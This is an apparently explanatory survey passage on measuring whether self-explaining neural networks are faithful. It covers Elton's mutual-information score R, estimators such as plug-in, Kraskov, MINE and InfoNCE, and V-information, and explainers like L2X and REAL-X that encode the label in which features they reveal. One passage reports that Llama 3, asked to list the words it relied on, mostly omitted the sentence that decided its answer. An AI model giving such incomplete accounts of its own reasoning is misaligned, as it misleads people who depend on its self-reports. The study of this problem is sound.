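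XOR (exclusive or) produces the opposite error. L₁ XOR L₂ is 1 when exactly one of the two units is 1. If L₁ is 0, the output equals L₂, and if L₁ is 1, the output is the opposite of L₂. In both cases the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so L₁ alone shares no information with it. By symmetry, the same is true of L₂. R is therefore zero, even though the diagnosis and the explanation are identical and come from the same two units.

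Measuring the layer as a whole instead of unit by unit would capture the 1 bit that the two units together share with the XOR output, but in a network without randomness it can't show whether the branches use the same features. The full layer of such a network always determines both outputs, so it shares all of H(D) with the diagnosis and all of H(Aⱼ) with the attribute, whichever features the branches use. The calculation would give the same result for every network whose outputs had those entropies. Measuring groups of a few units would detect some combinations, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the size of the layer.

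The last network in the table is the linear one from the discussion of joint training, with L₁ = size + spikes and L₂ = size − spikes. If size and spikes are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, each unit has a correlation of ±0.71 with each output, so each pair shares 0.5 bits of information. R is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Yet the two outputs share no information, because the diagnosis depends only on size and the explanation only on spikes.

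Elton wants to find out how far the attributes are "responsible for" the diagnosis, which is a causal question, but a positive R shows only that at least one unit is statistically related to both outputs. R will almost always be positive in a trained network with thousands of units when the attributes correlate with cancer in the data. The individual products are more useful than their sum because they give the builder a list of units to overwrite in an intervention.

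### No natural scale

Even when R reflects shared features, its size is hard to interpret. Measuring information in nats instead of bits multiplies R by 0.48. Duplicating every unit in the layer and halving the outgoing weights doubles R without changing the network's outputs.

How common an attribute is can also affect R, because a unit can't share more information with an output than that output's entropy. In Shen and colleagues' data, 88% of nodules have the same calcification label, while the sphericity labels are split 54 to 46. If the network's yes-or-no outputs are split in about the same proportions as the labels, a unit can share at most 0.52 bits with the calcification output but up to 0.99 bits with the sphericity output. Sphericity could therefore get a higher R than calcification just because its labels are more evenly split, even though the network predicts sphericity barely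 better than chance.

Continuous outputs cause a different problem because, as Lu notes, the mutual information between two continuous variables is infinite when one is a function of the other. A malignancy probability that depends on a single continuous unit would make R infinite, or undefined if that unit shared no information with the attribute. Grouping the values into bins avoids this, but R then depends on the choice of bins.

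A builder could divide R by √(Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D)² × Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)²), which puts it between 0 and 1 and removes the effects of the units of measurement and the copying. This makes R easier to compare between networks but no more valid, because the network with unrelated size and spikes would still get the maximum score of 1.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a mutual-information score that does have a natural scale. To calculate it, the paper estimates how much information the importance values of an explanation's five highest-ranked words jointly share with a yes-or-no label for the model's behaviour, then divides by the label's entropy. A result of 0.4 means the highlighted words account for 40% of the uncertainty about the label. Because the estimate uses all five values jointly, the score can also pick up combinations like XOR. But it doesn't examine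 the network's internal units, so it measures something different from Elton's.

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023), another later test, also does not examine the model's internal units. It estimates how much information an explanation shares with the input, to measure relevance, and with the target, to measure informativeness. The relevance scores tracked similarity of wording and meaning, but the informativeness scores depended on more than the quality of the reasoning.

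Elton's paper reports no experiment with R, and it is unclear whether anyone has since computed R on a real network. There is no known evidence of how often R's errors on small networks would occur in large ones.

### Predicting the diagnosis from the attributes alone

Elton suggests a second check that doesn't require access to the latent units. The builder trains a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores alone, then compares its accuracy with that of the network's own diagnosis branch. Elton concludes that if the separate model is less accurate, the network must be using additional features.

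In a May 2020 preprint, Elton called this the "more naive" method, but its logic is sounder than R's. If the network computed its diagnosis from the attribute scores alone, the best possible model given the same scores would be at least as accurate. If that model is less accurate than the network, the diagnosis must depend on something the scores don't contain.

A builder's trained model can do worse than the best possible one. For example, if a diagnosis is the XOR of two yes-or-no attributes, a logistic regression on those attributes would do no better than chance, although they determine the diagnosis completely. A shortfall is therefore convincing only if flexible models, trained on enough data, also fall short by more than sampling error. The separate model must also receive the network's own attribute scores at full precision, because with radiologists' ratings or rounded scores it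 could fall short even if the network used only its attribute scores.

Shen and colleagues' network would probably show a real shortfall. They acknowledge that their five attributes leave out nodule size and location, both of which earlier work had linked to malignancy. They also preserved the nodules' relative sizes when preparing the scans because they considered size useful. The trunk therefore receives information about size that none of the displayed attributes is meant to describe. A shortfall would show that the five attributes are an incomplete explanation, but it wouldn't identify the missing feature or show that the network ignores the attributes.

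Two models that are each right 84.2% of the time, as Shen and colleagues' network was, can still disagree on up to 31.6% of nodules if they make different errors. Training the separate model to predict the network's output instead of the true diagnosis reveals these disagreements case by case. But even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the network uses the attributes, because if it computes the attribute and the diagnosis from duplicated units, the attribute will predict the diagnosis every time without playing any part in computing it.

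### Uncertainty and out-of-domain warnings

The result of any such test describes the network's behaviour on the data used for the test. Elton argues that deep networks work by interpolating between training examples and can't be trusted far from them. As further safeguards, Elton therefore wants an uncertainty for both the diagnosis and the explanation, and a warning when an input is unlike the training data.

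To estimate the uncertainties, Elton prefers Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. Dropout, an approximation that requires less computation, switches off random units while the network makes repeated predictions for the same scan. If the spiculation score varies widely between runs, the radiologist should rely on it less.

Another approach, conformal prediction, guarantees how often a set of candidate answers will contain the true one. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks that first predict concepts and then compute the label from them. The method measures the error between the predicted and true concepts on held-out examples. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest error becomes the threshold. The network then outputs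 every set of concepts whose error would be within the threshold, instead of a single set.

The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is. A poor network has a larger threshold and less informative sets.

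Qian and colleagues then search for every label that the final layer could produce from concept scores within the threshold distance of the predicted ones. This carries uncertainty about the concepts over to the label, which separate error bars for the two outputs would not do. The method only works if the label is computed from the concepts, so it wouldn't transfer in this form to a network with parallel branches like DX-Caps. The 90% coverage is an average over cases, so it could be lower for a rare type of nodule. The guarantee is about whether the concepts are correct, not whether the explanation is faithful.

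Exchangeability fails when the new data differ from the held-out data, for example because a hospital uses a different scanner. Users would then need Elton's warning, which the system would give for any input outside the model's applicability domain. This idea comes from molecular modelling and refers to the region in which a model predicts well. Elton illustrates it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points.

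Elton advises reducing the number of dimensions first, and a rough calculation shows why. With 1,000 training points, a new point from the same source falls within the training range on any one measurement with probability 999/1,001. With 1,000 independent measurements, it falls within the range on all of them only about 13.5% of the time. Any point outside the range on even one measurement is outside the hull, so the warning would go off for at least 86% of ordinary cases. With few dimensions, the system can instead fail to warn about unfamiliar cases. If the training data consist of very small and very large nodules, a medium-sized one lies inside the hull and triggers no warning, even though the network has never trained on anything like it.

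## Estimating mutual information from limited data

Mutual information depends on unknown probabilities. To calculate Elton's R or a similar score, a builder has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of scans, and the estimated mutual information can be well above zero even when the true value is zero.

### Counting in bins

The simplest method divides a unit's activations into bins, counts the scans in each combination of bin and output level, and treats the proportions as probabilities. This gives the plug-in estimate. If a unit has nothing to do with the diagnosis, the counts will still be uneven by chance, and the formula treats that unevenness as dependence. The plug-in estimate can't go below zero, so chance errors don't cancel out. For independent variables with a and b categories and N samples, it averages roughly

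(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N) nats

With ten bins, five output levels and 100 scans, the formula gives 9 × 4 / 200 = 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits. This is only a first approximation, and each cell has only two scans on average. If all 50 cells are equally likely, the exact average is about 0.21 nats.

R multiplies two of these estimates for each unit and sums the products. Suppose a layer has 512 units, none related to the diagnosis or the attribute, and each output has five levels. If the two errors are independent, each product averages about 0.18 × 0.18, so noise alone gives an R of about 16.6. A layer in which one unit fully determined both outputs and the rest were irrelevant would have a true R of only 2.6.

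| Scans | Average estimate for an unrelated unit, nats | R from 512 unrelated units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |

The false total falls in proportion to 1/N² as scans are added, but it grows with the size of the layer. Shen and colleagues' network has at least 32,000 units where its branches split, so noise would contribute about 10 even with 1,000 scans. Conditional mutual information is even harder to estimate, because conditioning on a variable with four values multiplies the bias by about four.

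The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the expected bias, which *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) writes as d/(2N), where d is (a − 1)(b − 1) for a full table. According to *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026), a correction of this kind is especially useful for samples of up to about 200. The correction fails when the table has too many cells for the data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found that the correction subtracted 0.114 bits on average when samples were plentiful relative to the number of occupied states. When samples were scarce, it subtracted 3.739 bits on average and gave impossible values as low as −3.169 bits. The spread of the uncorrected estimates between training runs was 0.148 bits with plentiful samples and only 0.025 bits with scarce ones, even though the estimates were least accurate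 when samples were scarce.

Wider bins reduce the bias but lose information. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 0.83 nats. If we split each at its median, the resulting yes-or-no variables share only 0.28 nats, however much data we collect. Anyone reporting a result therefore has to state which bins they chose. *MCIR* (2026), which describes an explanation method based on mutual information, requires this.

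### Kernel density and nearest neighbours

Elton suggests kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up to estimate the probability density. Bump width matters in the same way as bin width. Narrow bumps turn chance gaps in the data into apparent structure and raise the mutual information estimate, while wide ones blur real structure and lower it. A builder can choose the width that makes held-out data most probable.

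This works for one unit and one continuous score but not for a whole layer. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If the finest detail in the density is a tenth of each variable's range, the sample must be much larger than 10 to the power of the number of variables. That means well over 100 samples for two variables and well over a million for six.

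Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid a fixed width by letting the data set the scale. For each scan, their method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two scans is the larger of their differences in x and y. It then counts the scans closer than that in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate in nats is

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

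Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets denote an average over all scans. With 1,000 scans and k = 3, counts of about 50 in each direction give an estimate near zero. If the counts are only about 10, scans close in x are usually close in y too, and the estimate is about 3.1 nats.

Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averaged zero, to within statistical error, for every pair of independent variables they tried. They couldn't prove that this always holds, but the result makes the method attractive for a sum like R, where small biases add up. They recommend k between 2 and 4 for estimating mutual information, and a much larger k for testing independence.

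The method has trouble with very skewed variables. It failed on one such distribution, but taking logarithms of both variables, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged, fixed the problem. Repeated values, such as rounded attribute scores, also give wrong results, and adding a tiny amount of noise fixes this by breaking the ties. For outputs with only a few levels, counting is simpler.

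### Neural lower bounds

Neural estimators are meant for images, text and whole layers. They train a second network, called a critic, to give a high score T(x, y) to values that come from the same scan and a low score to values from different scans. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) uses the bound

I(X;Y) ≥ E[T(x, y)] − ln E[e^T(x, y′)]

where y′ comes from a different scan. With the exact averages, the right side never exceeds the true mutual information. In practice, the second average may depend mostly on rare pairs with very high scores. If the sample contains none of them, the estimate is too high, and if it contains one, the estimate drops sharply.

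InfoNCE, a related method, is steadier. It takes K matching pairs at a time, and the critic has to pick out each x's partner from all K values of y:

I(X;Y) ≥ ln K + average of ln[e^T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ, yⱼ)]

The fraction can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't be positive and the estimate can't exceed ln K. For batches of 128, this limit is 7 bits. When Abdelaleem and colleagues tested data with 8 bits of mutual information, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, while SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's scores, overestimated badly as the sample grew.

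When the two variables shared 4 bits of information, both methods were accurate with a few hundred samples, even though each variable had 500 dimensions. The dependence in those data came from only ten hidden dimensions. When the same 4 bits were spread across 100 hidden dimensions, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples.

Even with a better critic, the number of samples limits how large a reliable lower bound can be. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves this for any method whose lower bound is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, such a method will report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. For 1,000 samples, that limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, even if the true value is hundreds of bits. Guaranteeing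 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof replaces a distribution's rare outcomes with equally likely ones, leaving at most about N² outcomes in total. Samples from the original and simplified distributions usually look alike, because a rare outcome hardly ever appears twice in a sample from either. A method that must be right about the simplified distribution therefore can't give a higher estimate for the original. Their result contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper, and they traced the contradiction to a misapplied inequality in that paper.

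These ceilings don't matter for the information between a unit and a yes-or-no diagnosis, which can't exceed 1 bit. They matter when both variables can carry many bits, as when a builder compares a layer with an image or a long text. McAllester and Stratos's theorem doesn't cover methods that make assumptions about the distribution, though such methods are only as reliable as their assumptions.

### What the benchmarks show

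*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared six estimators on data whose mutual information was known, and none was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Neural lower bounds worked in high dimensions but not when mutual information was high. MINDE, which is based on the diffusion models used to generate images, scaled better than either but needed the most data.

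Their image tests support compressing the data first. They paired photographs from the same class, so that the shared information was known, and used a trained network to reduce each photograph to 16 numbers. Kraskov and colleagues' estimator was then within 0.01 nats of every true value from 0 to 2.3. On uncompressed images of digits, that estimator didn't finish in the time allowed, and MINE was off by 0.24 to 0.40 nats whenever the true value was 0.5 or more. But compression can discard shared information, so a low estimate may be due to the compression rather than the model.

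Another nearest-neighbour method, WKL, had an error equal to the true mutual information on every test with the compressed photographs, as if it had returned zero each time. Choosing a nearest-neighbour method therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) introduced a modified InfoNCE and tested it on Gaussian data, digits and film reviews with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information. It followed the true values more closely than the other neural estimators, using batches of 64, a size at which ordinary InfoNCE can't give estimates above 6 bits. The method's designers ran these tests themselves on a standard benchmark, and Foresti and colleagues didn't include the method in their comparison.

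### Infinite information in deterministic networks

Sometimes even the true mutual information is useless. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examines the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers. If the input is continuous and the network has continuous activation functions and no randomness, this information is infinite, because an activation has unlimited decimal places and each one can reveal about 3.3 more bits about the input.

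For a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between a layer's activations and the input is usually constant. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and the activation functions always increase, as tanh does, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activations. The layer then shares 12 bits with the input before, during and after training.

Earlier studies had binned the activations and found that the mutual information fell during training, which they took as evidence that networks compress their inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate measures clustering. If the bins separate all 4,096 inputs at first, the estimate is 12 bits. If training then moves the activations for two equally common classes into two tight clusters, each within one bin, the estimate drops to 1 bit, even though the exact activations still identify every input.

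Adding random noise to each activation makes the true information finite, and its value then depends roughly on how many clusters remain distinguishable at that noise level. Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise into the network itself, during both training and measurement, so the result describes the network as it runs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with noise or binning that researchers apply only to take the measurement. On handwritten digits, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 made 50 and 51 errors on average, compared with 50 for a network without noise. At 0.5, they made 2,200.

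*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that when activations have no upper limit, the noise level has to be adapted to each layer every time. Measured differences between layers may then partly reflect the different noise levels.

Elton acknowledges the problem in a footnote and says that R is meant to measure mutual information over the data, not the flow of information through the network. A single unit usually shares a finite amount of information with the diagnosis, because the other units also affect the diagnosis and act like noise. But a builder still can't estimate that amount by counting exact activations. If 200 scans produce 200 different values of a unit, each value identifies one scan and hence its diagnosis, so the plug-in estimate equals the full entropy of the diagnosis whether or not the unit affects it.

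### Information that a given predictor can use

Mutual information counts anything that an ideal predictor could extract, however difficult the extraction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define an alternative that depends on who or what makes the prediction. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve:

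H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(y|x)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no input, and V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted and Y is categorical, V-information can't exceed mutual information, as long as V can predict the base rates of Y.

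Processing can raise V-information, although by the data-processing inequality it can't raise mutual information. If a diagnosis is the XOR of two independent yes-or-no units, logistic regression on the units does no better than chance, so the V-information is zero. If the next layer computes the XOR and stores it in one unit, logistic regression predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and the V-information rises to 1 bit, because the layer has done a computation that logistic regression can't. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information to a message but makes it far easier to use.

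V-information suits explanations because an explanation is useful only if its readers can use the information in it. If doctors are likely to combine attribute scores by simple addition, a linear family is a reasonable choice. Elton's second check, which trains a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores, measures V-information if the builder uses log loss instead of accuracy. Several scores for written explanations are also based on V-information.

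V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, when the family of predictors isn't too complex. The builder trains one model with the input and one without it, then compares their losses on held-out data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the result for a single case can be negative if the input made the prediction worse. The result always depends on the family, so a low value may mean only that the predictors were too simple.

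### A procedure for reporting an estimate

A builder should start with scans that were not used to train the network. Otherwise the outputs may reflect memorised labels, and the measured relationships may not hold for new patients. Choosing the bins and training any critic or predictor also require data separate from those used for the final measurement. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training a critic when its estimate on held-out data peaks, but report the estimate from the training data at that point. Because that estimate can be too high, they also repeat the estimation on smaller and smaller subsets of the data and extrapolate the trend to unlimited data. On 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

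The builder next computes a shuffled baseline by reassigning the outputs to scans at random, recalculating the score, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The results show what the estimator returns when there is no relationship, including any error that the bias formula misses. For R, the builder should keep each scan's diagnosis and attribute score paired, because shuffling them separately would also destroy the correlation between them. If the builder tests 512 units one by one against the top 5% of their shuffled values, about 26 unrelated units will pass by chance. The builder can prevent this by recording the highest value in the whole layer for each shuffle and comparing every unit with those values.

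Subtracting the average shuffled score corrects the bias only when the true dependence is weak. If a ten-bin unit fully determines a five-level output, most cells are empty and the plug-in estimate from 100 scans is about 0.02 nats too low, so subtracting the shuffled average of 0.18 nats would increase the error. Shuffling also does not remove the effect of a shared cause, such as nodule size.

The estimator also needs a test on synthetic data with known mutual information and the same number of samples and dimensions. Gaussian pairs are convenient because their correlation determines the mutual information exactly (0.22 nats for a correlation of 0.6). But they are unusually easy, and Foresti and colleagues found that every estimator did much worse after they distorted Gaussian data in ways that left the mutual information unchanged. A more demanding test replaces each Gaussian value with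 the real activation of the same rank, which also leaves the mutual information unchanged if there are no ties.

Finally, the builder should retrain the network several times and report the range of scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues use Kraskov and colleagues' estimator in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), and calculate 95% intervals from five training runs on different splits of the data. Resampling the same scans with replacement is a poor substitute, because it creates duplicates that a nearest-neighbour estimator treats as very close neighbours. The interval from retraining reflects how much the score varies between networks, but not a bias that affects every run equally.

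## Explanations that select part of the input, and selections that give away the answer

One large family of self-explaining models uses mutual information as its training objective. The family grew out of Lei and colleagues' word-selecting system for beer reviews. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form. A selector takes the whole input X and outputs a mask M, a list with a 1 for each feature it reveals and a 0 for each feature it hides. The predictor receives only the masked input, Z = M ⊙ X. Both are trained to maximise I(Y;Z), the information that the selection Z shares with the label Y. This objective is called the maximum-mutual-information (MMI) criterion.

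Without a limit on size, the best selection would be the entire input. For text, the usual limit is a penalty:

λ₁ |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The first part keeps the share of selected words near a target s, and the second favours unbroken phrases. Two later systems work on any kind of input. L2X, from 2018, selects the same number of features for every input. INVASE, which followed soon after, penalises each selected feature, so the number can vary from one input to the next.

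### From cross-entropy to mutual information

Training can't compute I(Y;Z) directly because the true probabilities p(y|z) are unknown. It uses the predictor's cross-entropy loss, which splits into two parts:

E[−log q(Y|Z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z))]

Here q is the predictor's output, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true distribution. It is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|Z), and therefore

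I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

The label's entropy, H(Y), doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.3 bits means that the selection carries at least 0.7 bits about the label. The bound is exact if the predictor is ideal. Similarly, *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that, with an ideal predictor, the average drop in loss from revealing one more feature equals that feature's conditional mutual information with the label.

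The masked input tells the predictor which positions the selector chose as well as the values at those positions. Writing X_M for the values,

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;X_M|M)

The objective rewards both terms equally, but a person who reads the explanation assumes that the information is in the values.

### One blank pixel

In a hypothetical set of images, half show a 0, half show a 1, and the top corners are always black. The selector reveals only the top-left pixel of every 0 and only the top-right pixel of every 1, and a special marker replaces all the other pixels. The mask then carries 1 bit of information about the label. The revealed pixel is always black, so its value adds nothing once the mask is known. The predictor learns that "left" means 0 and "right" means 1, and is 100% accurate, even though the stated explanation for each prediction is only that a corner of the image is black.

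In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that joint training favours such solutions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature is penalised, then the best solution never selects more than one feature. The proof relies on counting the possible masks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 masks reveal at most one pixel. The choice among them can carry up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits.

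The selector can give away the answer through its choice of pixels even when the labels are noisy. It can use each mask as a code for a set of class probabilities, and there are 307,721 masks that reveal at most two pixels.

This happened in practice with L2X, which classified 96.0% of MNIST digits correctly from a single pixel. As its designers intended, the predictor received no hidden pixel's value, but the selector had access to every pixel and encoded its own classification in the position of the pixel it chose. Contextual explanation networks can fail in the same way when the encoder generates one weight vector per class, and Jethani and colleagues warn about generated linear models for this reason.

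### Features that decide which other features matter

A selection can mislead even when every feature in it is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a doctor should look at cardiac imaging, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. They call troponin a control-flow feature because it determines which other features matter.

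A jointly trained selector can use troponin to choose between the two images and then leave it out of the explanation. The predictor infers the troponin result from which image it receives, so it loses no accuracy, and the penalty is smaller because the explanation has one fewer feature. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution under a per-feature penalty always leaves such features out, provided that each branch uses a different set of other features.

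They tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. L2X selected the eleventh feature for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although the label depended on it for every input. The rates were above zero because training didn't reach the optimum or, for L2X, because it had to select a fixed number of features even when it needed fewer.

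### Predictors trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues address this by training the predictor on masks that reveal nothing about the label. EVAL-X, their evaluation method, trains a separate network on inputs whose features are each hidden or kept by a coin toss. Since the coin tosses are independent of the input, the network can learn only from the values it receives. The builder then gives it the features the selector chose and measures its accuracy. REAL-X trains the selector with the same kind of network as its predictor, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector chose.

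To check that any improvement came from the random masks, they also built BASE-X, which trains the selector as REAL-X does but trains the predictor jointly. The results on MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Network given the full image | 97.8% | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

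L2X scored 11.4%, the same as a program that always answers "1", the most common digit in the test set. REAL-X did far better, but its score still fell by seven points when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor, even though both networks had trained on random masks. REAL-X's selector may have learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

On the artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time, though 3% to 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE. The last test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X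 with 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility, but here they agree with the EVAL-X results, which don't depend on human judgement.

EVAL-X is less reliable for small selections from large inputs. The random masks it is trained on reveal about 392 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and almost never fewer than 300, so it has to extrapolate when a selection contains only a few pixels. Jethani and colleagues checked its accuracy by training a separate model for every subset of features, and found that EVAL-X's scores were only slightly too low. But they could do this only on the datasets with 11 features, which have just 2,048 subsets, all covered by random masks.

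### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned these examples into a general definition. A selection encodes if knowing that the selector chose those features helps to predict the label even after their values are known. To measure this, let E_v be 1 when the selector chooses the set of features v and 0 otherwise. The amount of encoding is the average, over the selections that the selector makes, of

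I(E_v; Y | x_v = a)

where a is the values of the selected features. The condition on the values matters. A mask can legitimately share information with the label if the values that determined the mask are on display, and then the mask adds nothing to them.

Their three-bit example shows how this differs from EVAL-X. The bits a, b and c are independent and fair. If c is 1, the label copies a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it copies b with 90% probability. The table gives the average log loss of an ideal EVAL-X evaluator for four ways of selecting, calculated from their definitions:

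| Selection | Loss, bits | Encoding, bits | Loss + 20 × encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always a | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 3.57 |
| c, plus a or b as c dictates | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The complete explanation has the lowest loss, and Puli and colleagues prove that an optimal EVAL-X score always rules out encoding. But if the selector may show only one bit, the selection that hides c gets the best EVAL-X score. REAL-X has the same weakness because it uses this score to train its selector. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to selecting one of four patches in an image, it used a colour patch to choose which animal picture to show, but never showed the colour patch itself. It did this for every image in the dataset.

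*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown that EVAL-X could fail to detect selections based on the answer. One method in the paper uses only a model's predicted label for a film review and picks words statistically associated with that label. When it picked ten words, EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, which was above the cutoff, so the encoding was not detected.

Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a large weight times the amount of encoding. They used a weight of 20 in every experiment, as in the last column of the table. A selection that doesn't encode can't have a loss above H(Y), so a higher loss is a sign of encoding.

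They applied this to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on invented film reviews that described a day and a film with one adjective each. Some reviews then told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to list every word it relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which one was right. The STRIPE-X loss was 2.78 nats, well above the limit of 0.69.

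However, the large weight produces some odd rankings. In the three-bit example, always showing bit a ranks above showing whichever bit the label copies, although a is unrelated to the label half the time. A builder learns more from seeing the loss and the amount of encoding separately. Both depend on trained estimators, so a poorly fitted estimator can make a selection that does not encode the label look as if it does.

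### Choosing features one at a time

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard, which is that a selection should also reveal nothing about the values of the hidden features. They prove that this holds if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows.

They illustrate a violation with two independent bits whose sum is the label. The selector shows the predictor only the first bit for (1, 1), only the second for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither for (0, 0). Each combination of mask and visible value occurs with just one label, so the predictor is always right, even though it receives only three of the eight bits in the four possible inputs.

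Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the standard by construction. It starts with every feature hidden, reveals some, and uses their values to choose whether to stop or reveal more. It can never hide a revealed feature again. In the three-bit example, it would have to reveal c before using c to choose between a and b, so the explanation would include c. Likewise, a doctor could see that the method revealed the troponin result first and used it to choose the image.

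This guarantee requires that the first choice not depend on the input. That suits a table of medical tests, where the same test may be a sensible start for everyone, but it suits photographs less well, because the selector has to start looking for an object without knowing where it is.

### Switch features

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended the analysis of joint training to what they call switch features, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on one set of drinks when the temperature is below 20°C and another set when it is above. A jointly trained selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones. The predictor learns that a hidden temperature means warm weather, so it can predict profit as well as if the temperature were always shown.

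They prove that this scores better than the honest solution on the usual training objective. The selector can do it for whichever range is most common, so if 70% of days are warm, the temperature can be missing from 70% of the explanations. Their proof, unlike those of Jethani and colleagues, doesn't limit the number of classes or require each branch to use different features, and it also covers numerical predictions.

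On the same kind of artificial data as before, the switch was the sign of a variable that is positive half the time, so the selector could leave it out for 50% of inputs. INVASE identified it for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. Adding the switch feature wherever INVASE had missed it raised the share of relevant features found from 83–90% to more than 99%, so nearly all of INVASE's misses were of that feature.

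The Hide&Seek method keeps joint training but replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, so that no special marker tells the predictor what the selector has hidden. It also mixes values instead of making yes-or-no selections:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here mⱼ is between 0 and 1, and x̂ⱼ is the random draw. The median run took 5 seconds and identified the switch for every input. REAL-X also identified the switch for every input but took 76 seconds, and INVASE took 79 minutes. The results were worse with strongly correlated features from credit-card records. On the three tasks with a switch, the method found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

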